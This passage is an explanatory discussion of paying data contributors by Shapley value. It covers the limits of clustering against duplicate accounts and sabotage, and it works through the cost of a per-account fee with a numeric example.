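The method protects payments, but the copies still affect the final model if the developer trains it on everything that contributors submitted. The method also does not deal with sabotage. In the simulation, a contributor who corrupted some of its own labels still received 57% of what it would have earned with honest labels. Clustering is still useful for an audit, because an auditor who has linked several accounts can remove them together and see their combined effect.

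An auditor can't tell from records alone who owns an account, because one person with two accounts looks the same as two people who happen to submit the same data. The auditor needs other evidence, such as payment details, license documents or identity checks, and contributors lose some privacy by providing it. Charging a fee per account is an alternative, but it can be expensive for honest people. If eight contributors are all essential to a model, each has a Shapley value of 12.5% of the model's worth, and a second account would raise one contributor's total to 22.2%. To make that unprofitable, the fee would have to be at least 9.7% of the model's worth, which is more than three-quarters of what an honest contributor earns.
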